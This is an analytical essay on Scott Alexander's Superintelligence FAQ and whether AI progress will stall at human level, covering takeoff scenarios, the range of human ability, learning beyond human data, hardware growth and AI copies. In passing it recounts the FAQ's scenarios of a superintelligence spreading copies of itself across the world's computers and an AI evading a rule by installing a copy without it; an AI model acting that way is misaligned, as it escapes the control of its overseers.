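# Scott Alexander's Superintelligence FAQ on whether AI progress will stall at human level

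## What the FAQ says about AI passing human level

The *Superintelligence FAQ* is an introduction to the dangers of AI that is far more capable than people. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who at the time wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published it on the forum LessWrong on 20 September 2016. He adapted it loosely from *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligence is a mind "much more intelligent than any human". The FAQ assumes no background knowledge. Most of its six numbered parts open with a question that a doubtful newcomer might ask, with smaller questions nested under it.

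Alexander wrote in 2016 that no AI in the world could pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. A later editor's note in question 2 reports that the language model GPT-4 scores better than 89% of humans on the SAT, the LSAT and the bar exam. Another later note, at the top, warns that the FAQ is "several years out of date" and doesn't cover systems like GPT-4, but recommends it as "still a solid layman's introduction". In the comments, one reader in 2023 still sent laymen to the FAQ but wished for something newer.

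### Three claims in one objection

The plateau objection is that AI progress will stop, or nearly stop, at about human level, meaning performance about equal to a person's across most intellectual tasks. Someone who replies that AI will not stop there could be making any of three claims. The first is that minds well above human level are possible. The second is that AI will in fact pass human level, and will not get stuck there for lack of data, chips or money. The third is that AI will pass it quickly, in a few years or less. Each claim depends on the one before it but does not imply the next. Superhuman minds might be possible even if nobody ever manages to build one, or somebody might build one only after two centuries of slow work.

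Critics have disputed all three points. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the writer Kevin Kelly questions whether the limit on intelligence lies above human level. He argues that every physical quantity known to science is finite, so intelligence presumably is too, and then asks "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" The existence of a limit doesn't show that humans are at it, and Kelly raises that possibility only as a question. He also grants that calculators and search engines already exceed people in arithmetic and memory, so humans are not at the maximum in those areas. His main claim is that no single machine will do everything better than a person does. A more radical objection is that the idea of superintelligence makes little sense. The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* attributes to the essay "AI as Normal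 Technology" the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". That is an opponent's paraphrase, but the FAQ's arguments about speed would not answer the position it describes.

A newer form of the objection, based on how developers now build AI, is that a system that learns only from human writing shouldn't be expected to become better than humans. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, responds with the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which played far better than its programmers by doing some of the same things they did, only faster and more accurately. An AI could likewise learn general reasoning skills from people and then apply them with fewer errors. This is a decent answer to the worry that a machine can never surpass its sources, but a weaker one to the worry that progress gets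 much harder once good examples run short, because many fields have no test of success as clear as the rules for winning at chess.

Someone can give up the plateau objection entirely and still reject the claim of urgency. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, calls it "almost certain" that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours, quite possibly within our lifetimes, but denies that this is imminent.

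### Where the answer sits in the text

The FAQ has no question headed "Will AI stall?" *The Problem*, a 2025 introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), devotes its first numbered section to the point, under the heading "There isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". That section's opening paragraphs go straight from saying that progress does not stop at human level to saying that superintelligence is likely to follow quickly. The FAQ also treats whether AI will pass human level together with how fast it will do so, and it has less material on the first question than *The Problem* does.

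Alexander's answer begins in question 2, where the imaginary reader points out that AIs are not yet as smart as rats and asks whether it is too early to worry. He cites a survey of leading AI scientists, who predicted on average that machines would match people as early as 2040 and overtake them soon afterwards. The second forecast is the FAQ's most direct support for the prediction that AI will surpass humans, and Alexander reports it as expert opinion without giving an argument for it.

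In question 2.1, Alexander sorts the possibilities by the speed of takeoff, meaning how fast AI goes from below human level to far above it. For a slow takeoff he invents a scale, warning in capitals that IQ does not actually work like this. Rats score 10, chimps 30, "the village idiot" 60, average humans 100 and Einstein 200. Computers start level with rats in 2020 and gain two points a year. They match chimps in 2035, the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. By 2190 they reach 340, as far above Einstein as he is above the village idiot. (The dates after 2020 are five years late, since at two points a year computers would match chimps in 2030, but this doesn't affect the argument.) People in this scenario have plenty of warning, and the smartest humans stay ahead of the machines for fifty years after computers match the average person.

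In the FAQ's moderate takeoff, AI makes scattered gains for decades and by 2047 shows some vaguely human-like abilities, at the level of a young child. In late 2065 it is still less intelligent than a smart adult, but in 2066 it is far smarter than Einstein. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from below human level to far above it in days or weeks.

All three scenarios in question 2.1 end with AI far above Einstein, and none has progress stalling at 100 or 200 on the FAQ's intelligence scale. Slow takeoff comes closest to a plateau, but even there computers gain the same two points a year at Einstein's level as they did at the rat's.

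The FAQ's takeoff labels are also imprecise. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, complains in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are very unclear concepts, and the FAQ supports his complaint. Its slow takeoff runs from rat to far beyond Einstein, while the single year in its moderate takeoff covers only the range from just below a smart adult upwards. The slow scenario takes fifty years or more to cover roughly the same range. No scenario in question 2.1 covers it in five or fifteen years, though a page later Alexander describes six years from average human to superintelligence as moderate.

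That gap matters because Alexander's own later estimate falls into it. *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, gives odds on the length of what he calls the superhuman gap. This is the time between AI being able to do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI clearly outclassing the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He put a 25% chance on less than one year, 50% on less than four and 75% on less than ten, which leaves 25% for ten years or more. The thresholds differ from the FAQ's, so the match is rough, but the moderate and fast takeoffs he described in 2016 together get about a 25% chance. One reason he gives for a longer gap is that training data make it easier to improve within the human range than to go beyond it. The FAQ does not include this reason, which is close to what a careful defender of the plateau objection would say.

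In the rest of part 2, Alexander argues that AI will progress quickly. He argues for a moderate takeoff in 2.1.1, using the history of computer Go and a revised scale of intelligence on which all humans are close together. In 2.1.2 he argues for a fast takeoff, based on faster hardware and AI that improves itself, and in 2.1.2.1 he responds to the objection that this reasoning extrapolates an exponential trend too far. None of these arguments involves copying, which later writers often list among the reasons AI would surpass us. Alexander discusses copying in 3.1.2, where a superintelligence spreads copies of itself through the world's computers, and in 5.3, where an AI gets around a rule by installing a copy that lacks it. In both places he presents copying as something a dangerous AI does, and he draws no conclusion from it about how far or how fast AI will progress.

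Some of these questions touch on whether human level is a ceiling for AI. A Go program surpassed the best human players, so human level was not a ceiling in Go. In 2.1.2, Alexander also suggests that human brains may have stopped growing because babies' heads had to fit through the birth canal. If so, human intelligence was limited partly by an accident of anatomy that does not apply to computers. He mentions this while arguing about hardware and does not develop it.

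Alexander explains in question 2.2 that the FAQ discusses speed at length because it argues for starting safety research early, which would be pointless if a takeoff lasted centuries. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Alexander takes the comparison literally and imagines a hundred colonists, doubling every twenty years on a planet with room for ten billion. He calculates that they would reach 75% of the limit after 458 years and hit it after 464, leaving six years to act. His arithmetic is off. At that rate the dates are about 523 and 532 years, which would still leave only eight or nine years to act. Growth in the Mars example stops at the planet's capacity. Alexander gives AI a similar stopping point only in 2.1.2, where self-improvement continues until it meets some physical limit, which he places far above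 Einstein's intelligence.

A year before the FAQ, Alexander had already set aside the question of whether AI would pass human level. *SSC Discussion*, a LessWrong thread about his May 2015 post "No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work", quotes the post's five premises. The second is that once humanity creates human-level AI, progress will continue until AI is far above human level. He gave each of the first three premises more than 95%, because they only describe what happens "if trends continue moving towards a certain direction without stopping". This is circular as an answer to the plateau objection, since whether the trend stops is what is in dispute. He had little reason to notice, because by his account none of his commenters seriously challenged those premises. They doubted that there was any point in working on the problem so soon.

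His hedging in the FAQ follows the same division. He is tentative about speed throughout. He writes that it is "hard to say" what a computer two hundred times more powerful would do for a human-level AI, and he calls the runaway loop of self-improvement "just one more possibility" alongside the other reasons for expecting a moderate or fast takeoff. In part 6 he allows that superintelligence may be centuries away, but he does not consider anywhere in the FAQ the chance that it will never come.

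### What readers believed in 2016

Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment* offers some evidence on whether Alexander's audience needed the missing argument. In that post, published on 22 September 2016, he asked his readers to read an essay on AI risk and answer questions about it. He had been trying to write his own persuasive essay and wanted to find out whether an existing one worked better. He especially wanted responses from people who knew nothing about the subject or thought it was stupid.

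About 3,000 people took part. As Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* explains, the last digit of a reader's birth date decided which of five essays they read. Four were about AI risk: a draft of the FAQ, a long piece from the blog Wait But Why, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, argued that we may not live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 70% of readers said they finished their essay. About half gave ratings from 1 to 10 before reading as well as after, and the half who skipped the first round ended up in much the same place. The averages were these:

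| Likelihood that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches human level by 2100 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| AI at human level goes on to superintelligence in 30 years or less | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| AI at human level goes on to superintelligence in a year or less | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligence becomes hostile to people | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| people lose to a superintelligence that is hostile | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Overall concern about AI risk, the measure Alexander had chosen in advance, rose by about half a point, and roughly two-thirds of the effect remained after a month. The four AI essays beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin but did not differ significantly from one another. The averages in the table pool the essays, so they cannot isolate the FAQ's effect, but its readers were somewhat underrepresented among those whose concern rose by three points or more. One commenter suspected that people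 could tell an essay was trying to persuade them and might have raised their ratings slightly to oblige a blogger they liked.

The second row bears on the plateau objection. Before reading anything, the respondents rated the step from human-level AI to superintelligence within 30 years at 7.3, the highest of the five figures and well above the 5.7 they gave to human-level AI arriving this century. Alexander remarked that he found less opposition than he expected to the idea that AI would eventually become superintelligent. The respondents' doubts were about whether human-level AI would come soon and whether a takeoff could happen within a year, and the essays moved them a little on both.

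So the objection was probably a minority view in this group, though we can't tell from the average how small a minority. A mean of 7.3 fits a group in which everyone is fairly confident about as well as one in which a quarter answer 2 and the rest answer 9. A low rating could also come from someone who expects superintelligence after sixty years. The group was also unusually familiar with the debate over AI risk. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% claimed at least a pretty good familiarity with it, so most had probably met Bostrom's or Alexander's arguments before they took the survey. Some sceptics commented on the call for participants. One of them, Dan Simon, argued that our notion of intelligence is so bound up with our notion of a human being that "superintelligence" collapses under examination, an objection that doesn't depend on how fast AI progresses.

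## How wide the range of human ability is

In the FAQ's slow takeoff, computers need fifty years to get from the average person to Einstein. In question 2.1.1 of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander cuts this to one year, although computers still gain two points a year. He complains that his own slow scenario was "loading the dice" and redraws the scale with all humans close together near the top. His scores and dates are these:

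| | First scale | Reached in | Revised scale | Reached in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

On both scales, AI takes thirty years to get from rat to village idiot. Getting from village idiot to Einstein then takes seventy years on one scale and five on the other, so the conclusion depends on how far apart the scale places those two. That distance can predict progress only if each point takes AI developers a fixed amount of work, since otherwise there is no reason to expect a steady two points a year.

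Alexander bases the new spacing on evolution. By his figures, the step from the first rat-like creatures to chimps took about fifty million years and major changes to several brain structures, while the step from chimps to humans took only five million years and very minor changes. The gap between an average person and Einstein is ordinary random variation, which needed no evolution. If these times strictly set the spacing, though, the average human would be three points above the chimp rather than thirty-eight, and computers would cover the distance in eighteen months. Alexander didn't go that far, so his revised numbers are a guess inspired by evolution. The time natural selection took to produce a change is also weak evidence about how long engineers will take, since they aren't starting from a chimp's brain.

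The revised scale is based on a picture from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He drew a line with the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a long empty stretch to their right. He was measuring distance in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ only by "engine tweaks". When Yudkowsky showed the picture at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Alexander's one-year step depends on people being close together on this line. His answer to the plateau objection requires only that there be room to the right of Einstein, which could be true however far apart people are.

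### How long machines took in practice

Alexander also used a real case, the history of computer Go, and added fifty years to its dates to create his moderate takeoff scenario. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won NT$250,000 for beating an 11-year-old who gave it an eleven-stone head start. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Progress in the final six months was startlingly fast, but by Alexander's own account it took eighteen years for programs to go from below a child's level to above the champion's.

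Evidence that AI usually crosses the human range slowly predates the FAQ. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Katja Grace (2015) showed that chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Backgammon programs took about two decades, and Go programs had been improving gradually for years before AlphaGo. She argued that general ability probably wouldn't jump either, because it combines many skills that each cross the human range slowly and at different times.

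AI Impacts, the research project Grace was writing for, later produced more careful dates. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives 49 years, from a beginner-level program in 1957 to one rated above every human in 2006. The crossing took more than thirty years in Go, ending in 2017 (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020), and about 38 years in English draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). In the video game StarCraft, programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020). Progress was much faster on ImageNet, a test of classifying images, where AI Impacts (2020) counted only three years from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

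The chess figures are also relevant to the plateau objection because they show no sign of a slowdown at the level of the best human. On Elo, the usual rating scale for chess, programs went from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or roughly 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558, so programs gained roughly 47 points a year once they were above the human range. The comparison is rough, and the 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source.

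If AI improves at a steady pace, a wider range of human ability takes longer to cross, but its width doesn't stop progress at the top. Progress through a wide range can still look like a stall over a short period. Someone who followed computer chess for only one decade in the middle of the crossing would have seen programs that beat some people and lost to others at both the start and the end of the decade.

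It is less clear how much we can learn about general intelligence from chess. One commenter on Grace's 2015 post pointed out that a strong chess player is both clever and heavily trained, so the wide range in chess ability could mostly reflect differences in practice. This seems to me the best objection to her data. AI Impacts concedes in *The range of human intelligence* that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently, for example because training matters less. Its evidence from other fields has the same weakness, since some of the differences there must also come from learning. The top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, and in one year of the Putnam mathematics competition a third of the entrants scored nothing while somebody scored 100.

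AI Impacts has a better reply to the argument from similar brains. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and they can make brains of nearly the same design perform very differently. Breaking a random part will often make a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or would be easy to improve. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* gives an extreme example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, yet when AI passed "dead-human-level" years ago, it was not about to pass living humans. If this is right, the similarity of human brains is almost no evidence of how quickly AI will cross the human range, and Alexander's evolutionary argument loses most of its force.

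### Alexander's second thoughts

In his 2017 essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander quoted the Go passage from his FAQ and said he had found Yudkowsky's argument "really convincing" when he first heard it. He then called Grace's evidence "overall very convincing" and spent the rest of the essay trying to reconcile the two.

Alexander usually likes explanations based on harmful mutations, but he thought this one left too much out, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably bigger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He suggested that human brains may not be built for chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer to run only Minecraft, so she has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Most people might play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while a few use more of the brain's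 real power. Driving counted against this idea, because it relies on abilities brains are built for, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and best human drivers.

He also considered that machines might be much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others, and that their average just happens to fall in the human range. He was sure this happens, but found it surprising that the average would fall there so often.

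The remaining possibility was that the human range really is vast. To illustrate it, Alexander made up a "Zoological IQ" with mice at 10, chimps at 20, the village idiot at 50, the average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. In the FAQ, he had called almost exactly this scale "ridiculous" from an evolutionary perspective. He now thought it explained the data very well, though he found it shocking, and his only argument against it was a feeling that it couldn't be true.

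A vast range of human ability would not make Alexander much less worried. Linear progress would take a long time to cross that range in areas such as common sense or scientific planning. But if evolution produced such a wide range in so short a time, then intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is easy to make bigger once it has been invented. A wide range therefore suggests that intelligence can go far beyond human level, even though it undermines the FAQ's one-year step.

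In 2025, after someone on X called his picture of a tiny gap completely wrong, Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, by which he meant the time AI would need to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He did not retract his view of the space above Einstein. He added that this time was less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, a little over five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models released in 2024.

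Some people defended the picture more firmly than he did. One argued that even if AI took another ten years to get past Einstein, the rise would look close to vertical on a chart of AI's history. That is true, but a former MIRI employee remembered the claim as being about days, weeks or months, which is a different forecast from several years. Another defender argued that the crossing would be slow because of how models are trained, even if people are close together in ability. Developers can teach a model to imitate ordinary people by collecting text from the internet, but a collection of brilliant people's thinking is very hard to assemble.

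### Learning from people and going beyond them

If good examples become scarce near the top of the human range, they run out altogether beyond it. Hence the newer plateau objection, that AI trained on human writing can't surpass people. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, gave it a precise form and proved it for a simple case. Suppose k players supply the data, each equally likely to appear in any position, and fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that player i makes move y in position x. A perfect imitator learns their average:

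f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y|x)

The expected score R is linear in these probabilities, so the imitator's expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ). An average can't exceed the largest value in it, so the imitator's expected score can't be higher than the best player's.

The same proof also shows how a model can outperform the players it imitates. Suppose each of a hundred players finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes some mistake of their own. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40% of the time, but a program that always plays the crowd's most common move finds it every time. Developers get this effect by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess games from the website Lichess, training each model only on players below a certain rating.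 At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Their explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way.

This does answer the objection, but only to a small extent, and Zhang and colleagues say that it offers no evidence of a model finding solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add that a model can draw on each expert where that expert is strongest, or combine facts that no single expert knows all of. They also tested the averaging of errors, using simulated experts who each had only 20% of a set of invented facts right. A model that learned from a hundred of them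 answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. In all these cases the model still starts from what somebody in its data already knows.

Learning from results is a stronger reply. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, starts from the premise that people often can't demonstrate how to reach an answer but can check it. The model tries its own paths, a program grades the final answers, and training makes the successful paths more likely. Because the model needs no human examples of the path, their quality doesn't limit it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that surpassed humans without studying any human games. It learned by playing against itself, and the rules determined who won. This method, called reinforcement learning, has also produced superhuman systems for strategy video games and for improving algorithms,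 according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that automatic scoring alone doesn't free a model from human supervision, because each new task needs new targets, such as reference answers or test suites. A defender of the plateau objection can still argue that AI will pass us wherever a computer can mark the work but get stuck in fields without clear tests, such as law or medicine.

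### The evidence of late 2026

The objection has failed in mathematics, where a computer can check the work. On 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, as they explain in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Human mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis for 167 years, so there was no proof for Claude to copy. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

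Paid freelance work is harder to grade. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. This rise within about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress stalls wherever a program can't do the grading. But the new model still falls short of the professional on most projects, so the results don't show what will happen once AI reaches the professional's level.

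Some of the models' remaining weaknesses are in things people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly on every repeated try and every slightly altered version. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images.

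In his 2015 essay "Should AI Be Open?", Alexander described a hard takeoff, meaning a very fast one, as a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The real interval was much longer than a month. The imaginary reader of the FAQ put AI below rats in September 2016, and the proof came ten years later. If we count from the village idiot and accept Yudkowsky's date of 2024 for that level, the proof took two to two and a half years. The village idiot and Einstein are five years apart on the FAQ's revised scale and seventy on the first, so the narrow range looks like the better guide in mathematics. But mathematics is one of AI's strongest subjects, and over the same years AI has not matched an ordinary professional on the Remote Labor Index.

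Alexander treats intelligence as a single rising quantity, both in his two scales and in his example of the proof and the ring around the sun. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject that assumption in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any formula for combining these into one score has an about equally plausible rival that gives a very different result. "Human level" is therefore vague, and it also shifts, since people tend to stop counting a skill as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it. On this view, an AI that proves a famous theorem but misreads a picture isn't at some average of the two levels.

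This fits Alexander's suggestion in his 2017 essay that machines are far above us in some parts of a task and far below us in others. It also makes a general plateau at human level harder to believe, because dozens of separate abilities would all have to stop at about the same level. The one good reason to expect that was that AI imitates human writing, and that reason has not held in mathematics. Someone could still argue that AI will stall at human level in one skill, such as running a long project without supervision, but they would have to explain what is special about the human level of that skill.

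## Faster hardware and many copies

In question 2.1.2 of the *Superintelligence FAQ*, Alexander imagines that Google has built a human-level AI on a computer like AlphaGo's, and that the Chinese government moves the program to TaihuLight, the fastest supercomputer of 2016. He puts AlphaGo's hardware at about 0.5 petaflops and TaihuLight at almost 100, so the program would have two hundred times as much computing power. (He defines a petaflop as a trillion operations a second. It is a quadrillion, but the error doesn't affect the ratio.) Alexander says the AI might become more intelligent, because intelligence seems to benefit from more computing power, or it might have exactly the same thoughts two hundred times faster.

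### Bigger brains

Alexander uses evidence from biology to argue that more compute makes a mind smarter. He writes that larger brains go with greater intelligence, both between species and between people. He adds that our ancestors became more intelligent too quickly for evolution to have invented complicated new algorithms, so it seems to have just given them more neurons. On the FAQ's invented IQ scale, he thinks a jump from 100 to 20,000 might be unrealistic, but he suggests that TaihuLight could raise the AI to 200 or 300.

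This evidence is fairly thin. Alexander says only a few hundred thousand years separate us from the australopithecines, the small-brained apes from which humans probably descend. They lived about two to four million years ago, so evolution had roughly ten times as long to change the brain's design as he assumes. Elephants also have larger brains than people do, and brain size can't explain much of the difference in what people achieve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out that researchers vary only modestly in brain size, yet in some fields the exceptional ones are hundreds of times more productive than their peers. They take this as a sign that modest improvements in AI models could have large effects, but it also implies that productivity depends heavily on something other than brain size.

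The same passage of the FAQ comes closest to directly answering the plateau objection. Alexander asks why our ancestors' brains stopped adding neurons if more neurons kept making them smarter. He isn't sure, but he suggests the width of the birth canal and a rising risk of brain cancer, neither of which would limit a computer. However, he doesn't rule out that extra neurons had stopped adding much intelligence. If so, the human brain is close to a point of diminishing returns, and a plateau near human level would be less surprising.

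MacAskill and Moorhouse make a better argument of the same kind. If brains follow the same trade-off between size and training data as current AI systems, a human brain should ideally learn from about 10,000 times more data than anyone encounters in a lifetime. Lifespan would then limit people but not AI. This is a big assumption, since the rule comes from experiments on language models.

Brains are also an imperfect comparison for the move to TaihuLight, because an animal with a bigger brain has grown and trained a bigger network, whereas a program on a bigger computer is the same network with more time to think. More thinking can partly make up for less training. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2021 experiment by Jones on a simple board game, in which ten times more compute in training cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen. At that rate, two hundred times more thinking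 is worth about ninety times more training. They estimate that GPT-4 had 100,000 to a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, counting improvements in algorithms. With that increase, OpenAI's models went from writing grammatical nonsense to giving good answers about science and law. A ninetyfold increase is between a third and two-fifths as large on a logarithmic scale, so it could plausibly make an AI noticeably smarter, but it is weak support for a leap to superintelligence.

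### The same thoughts, faster

The argument from speed doesn't depend on what makes a mind smart. Alexander supposes that an Einstein-level AI on AlphaGo's hardware makes one revolutionary breakthrough every five years, as Einstein himself might have. On the TaihuLight supercomputer, it would make one about every nine days, which he rounds to a week. He predicts that the top computer of 2026 will be a hundred times faster than TaihuLight, which would shorten the interval to a little over two hours.

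He based this forecast on his belief that the top machine had also become a hundred times faster over the previous decade. The actual increase was more than three hundredfold. TOP500 (2006), the project that ranks supercomputers twice a year, listed the leader of November 2006, IBM's BlueGene/L, at 0.28 petaflops. TOP500 (2016) listed TaihuLight at 93 petaflops. Growth then slowed sharply. TOP500 (2026) lists the leader in November 2026, LineShine, at 2,198 petaflops, about 24 times TaihuLight's speed. On LineShine, Alexander's Einstein would need ten hours for each breakthrough instead of two, which barely weakens the argument.

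The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers is no longer a good guide to the computers that run AI. It measures arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which suits scientific simulations. AI developers can train models with less precise numbers, of 16 or even 8 bits, and chips designed for these perform many more operations a second. *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (TOP500, 2026) reports that the second-ranked machine, El Capitan, runs nine times faster on a test that allows mixed precision than on the ranking's own test. LineShine, which has no chips built for low precision, comes only fourth on the mixed-precision test. The ranking can also miss a company's largest AI computers, because owners choose whether to enter them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes this problem and finds that the 16-bit performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to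 2025. The performance of the TOP500 leader has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2016.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures data centres in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about a quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. On paper, one H100 has twice the computing power Alexander gave for AlphaGo's entire system. In May 2026 the largest site, Meta's Prometheus, had the equivalent of 760,000 H100s, or roughly 8,000 times TaihuLight's speed. This comparison favours the newer hardware because its speed is measured at lower precision. Dividing by 24, the largest gain that mixed precision gave any machine in TOP500's June test, still leaves an increase of more than 300 times. Alexander's forecast was therefore too low for AI data centres, the hardware that matters to his argument, although it was too high for the ranking he used.

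These figures don't measure how fast a single AI could think, because large computers get their power mostly from having many cores. LineShine has 13.8 million cores, each running at 1.55 gigahertz, which is slower than the processor in many laptops. More cores help when a job divides into separate pieces, but many steps in a train of thought depend on earlier ones. Someone with two hundred times as many chips will therefore find it easier to run two hundred AIs than to run one AI two hundred times faster.

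### Many copies

Alexander mentions copies only as something a dangerous AI might make. But Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence*, the book the FAQ draws on, that a large enough group of minds could be superintelligent as a whole even if no member is. He also lists the ease of copying software among the advantages machines have over brains.

Educating a person takes more than twenty years, and nobody can transfer the result to someone else. Once a developer has trained an AI, another copy needs only the hardware to run it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists copying among the digital advantages that grow with more compute. Developers can copy an AI's memories along with its code, so each copy starts with everything the original has learned. They can also pause copies that have no work and pass on what one copy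 learns to all the others.

Suppose AI progress stalled for good at the level of a competent engineer, as the plateau objection predicts. A company with enough chips could still run a million such engineers day and night, and cheaper chips the following year would let it run more. Their total output could keep growing even though each AI stayed at human level. Genewein and colleagues consider a plateau near human intelligence unlikely, at least for collectives of AIs.

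MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast such a workforce could grow. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Less than three years later, a better model did this for about four cents, so the price fell roughly tenfold a year. Over the same period, the hardware available for running models grew about 2.5-fold a year. At these combined rates, the number of AIs could grow 25-fold a year, while total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. In three years, a thousand AI researchers would become more than fifteen million, while a thousand human researchers would become fewer than 1,160.

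The tenfold fall in price is the least certain part, because it is based largely on scores on one broad exam, and models can improve faster at exams than at research. Genewein and colleagues estimate more conservatively that better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms together raise effective compute about tenfold a year. At that rate, a thousand AI researchers would still become a million in three years.

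All these copies need chips and electricity. The largest AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), while the city of San Diego uses about 800 on average. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if the trends they measured continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and nine gigawatts, more power than any existing industrial site uses. They expect power to be the main constraint. A power shortage would slow the growth in copies, but their number would still grow as long as algorithms kept getting more efficient. If efficiency stopped improving instead, the 2.5-fold growth in hardware would still be far faster than the growth in human researchers.

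### Fast dogs and identical twins

The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects that speed isn't intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he adapts an idea from the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, arguing that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. He adds that human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, which a faster processor may not replace.

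This counts against anyone who expects speed alone to raise an AI from below human level to above it, but it counts for little against Alexander, who imagines speeding up a mind already as able as Einstein's. Such a mind can do physics, and at two hundred times the speed it would do a thousand years of thinking in five. In 2016 Walsh himself expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, so he wasn't defending the plateau objection. He doubted only that the AI's intelligence would then grow exponentially.

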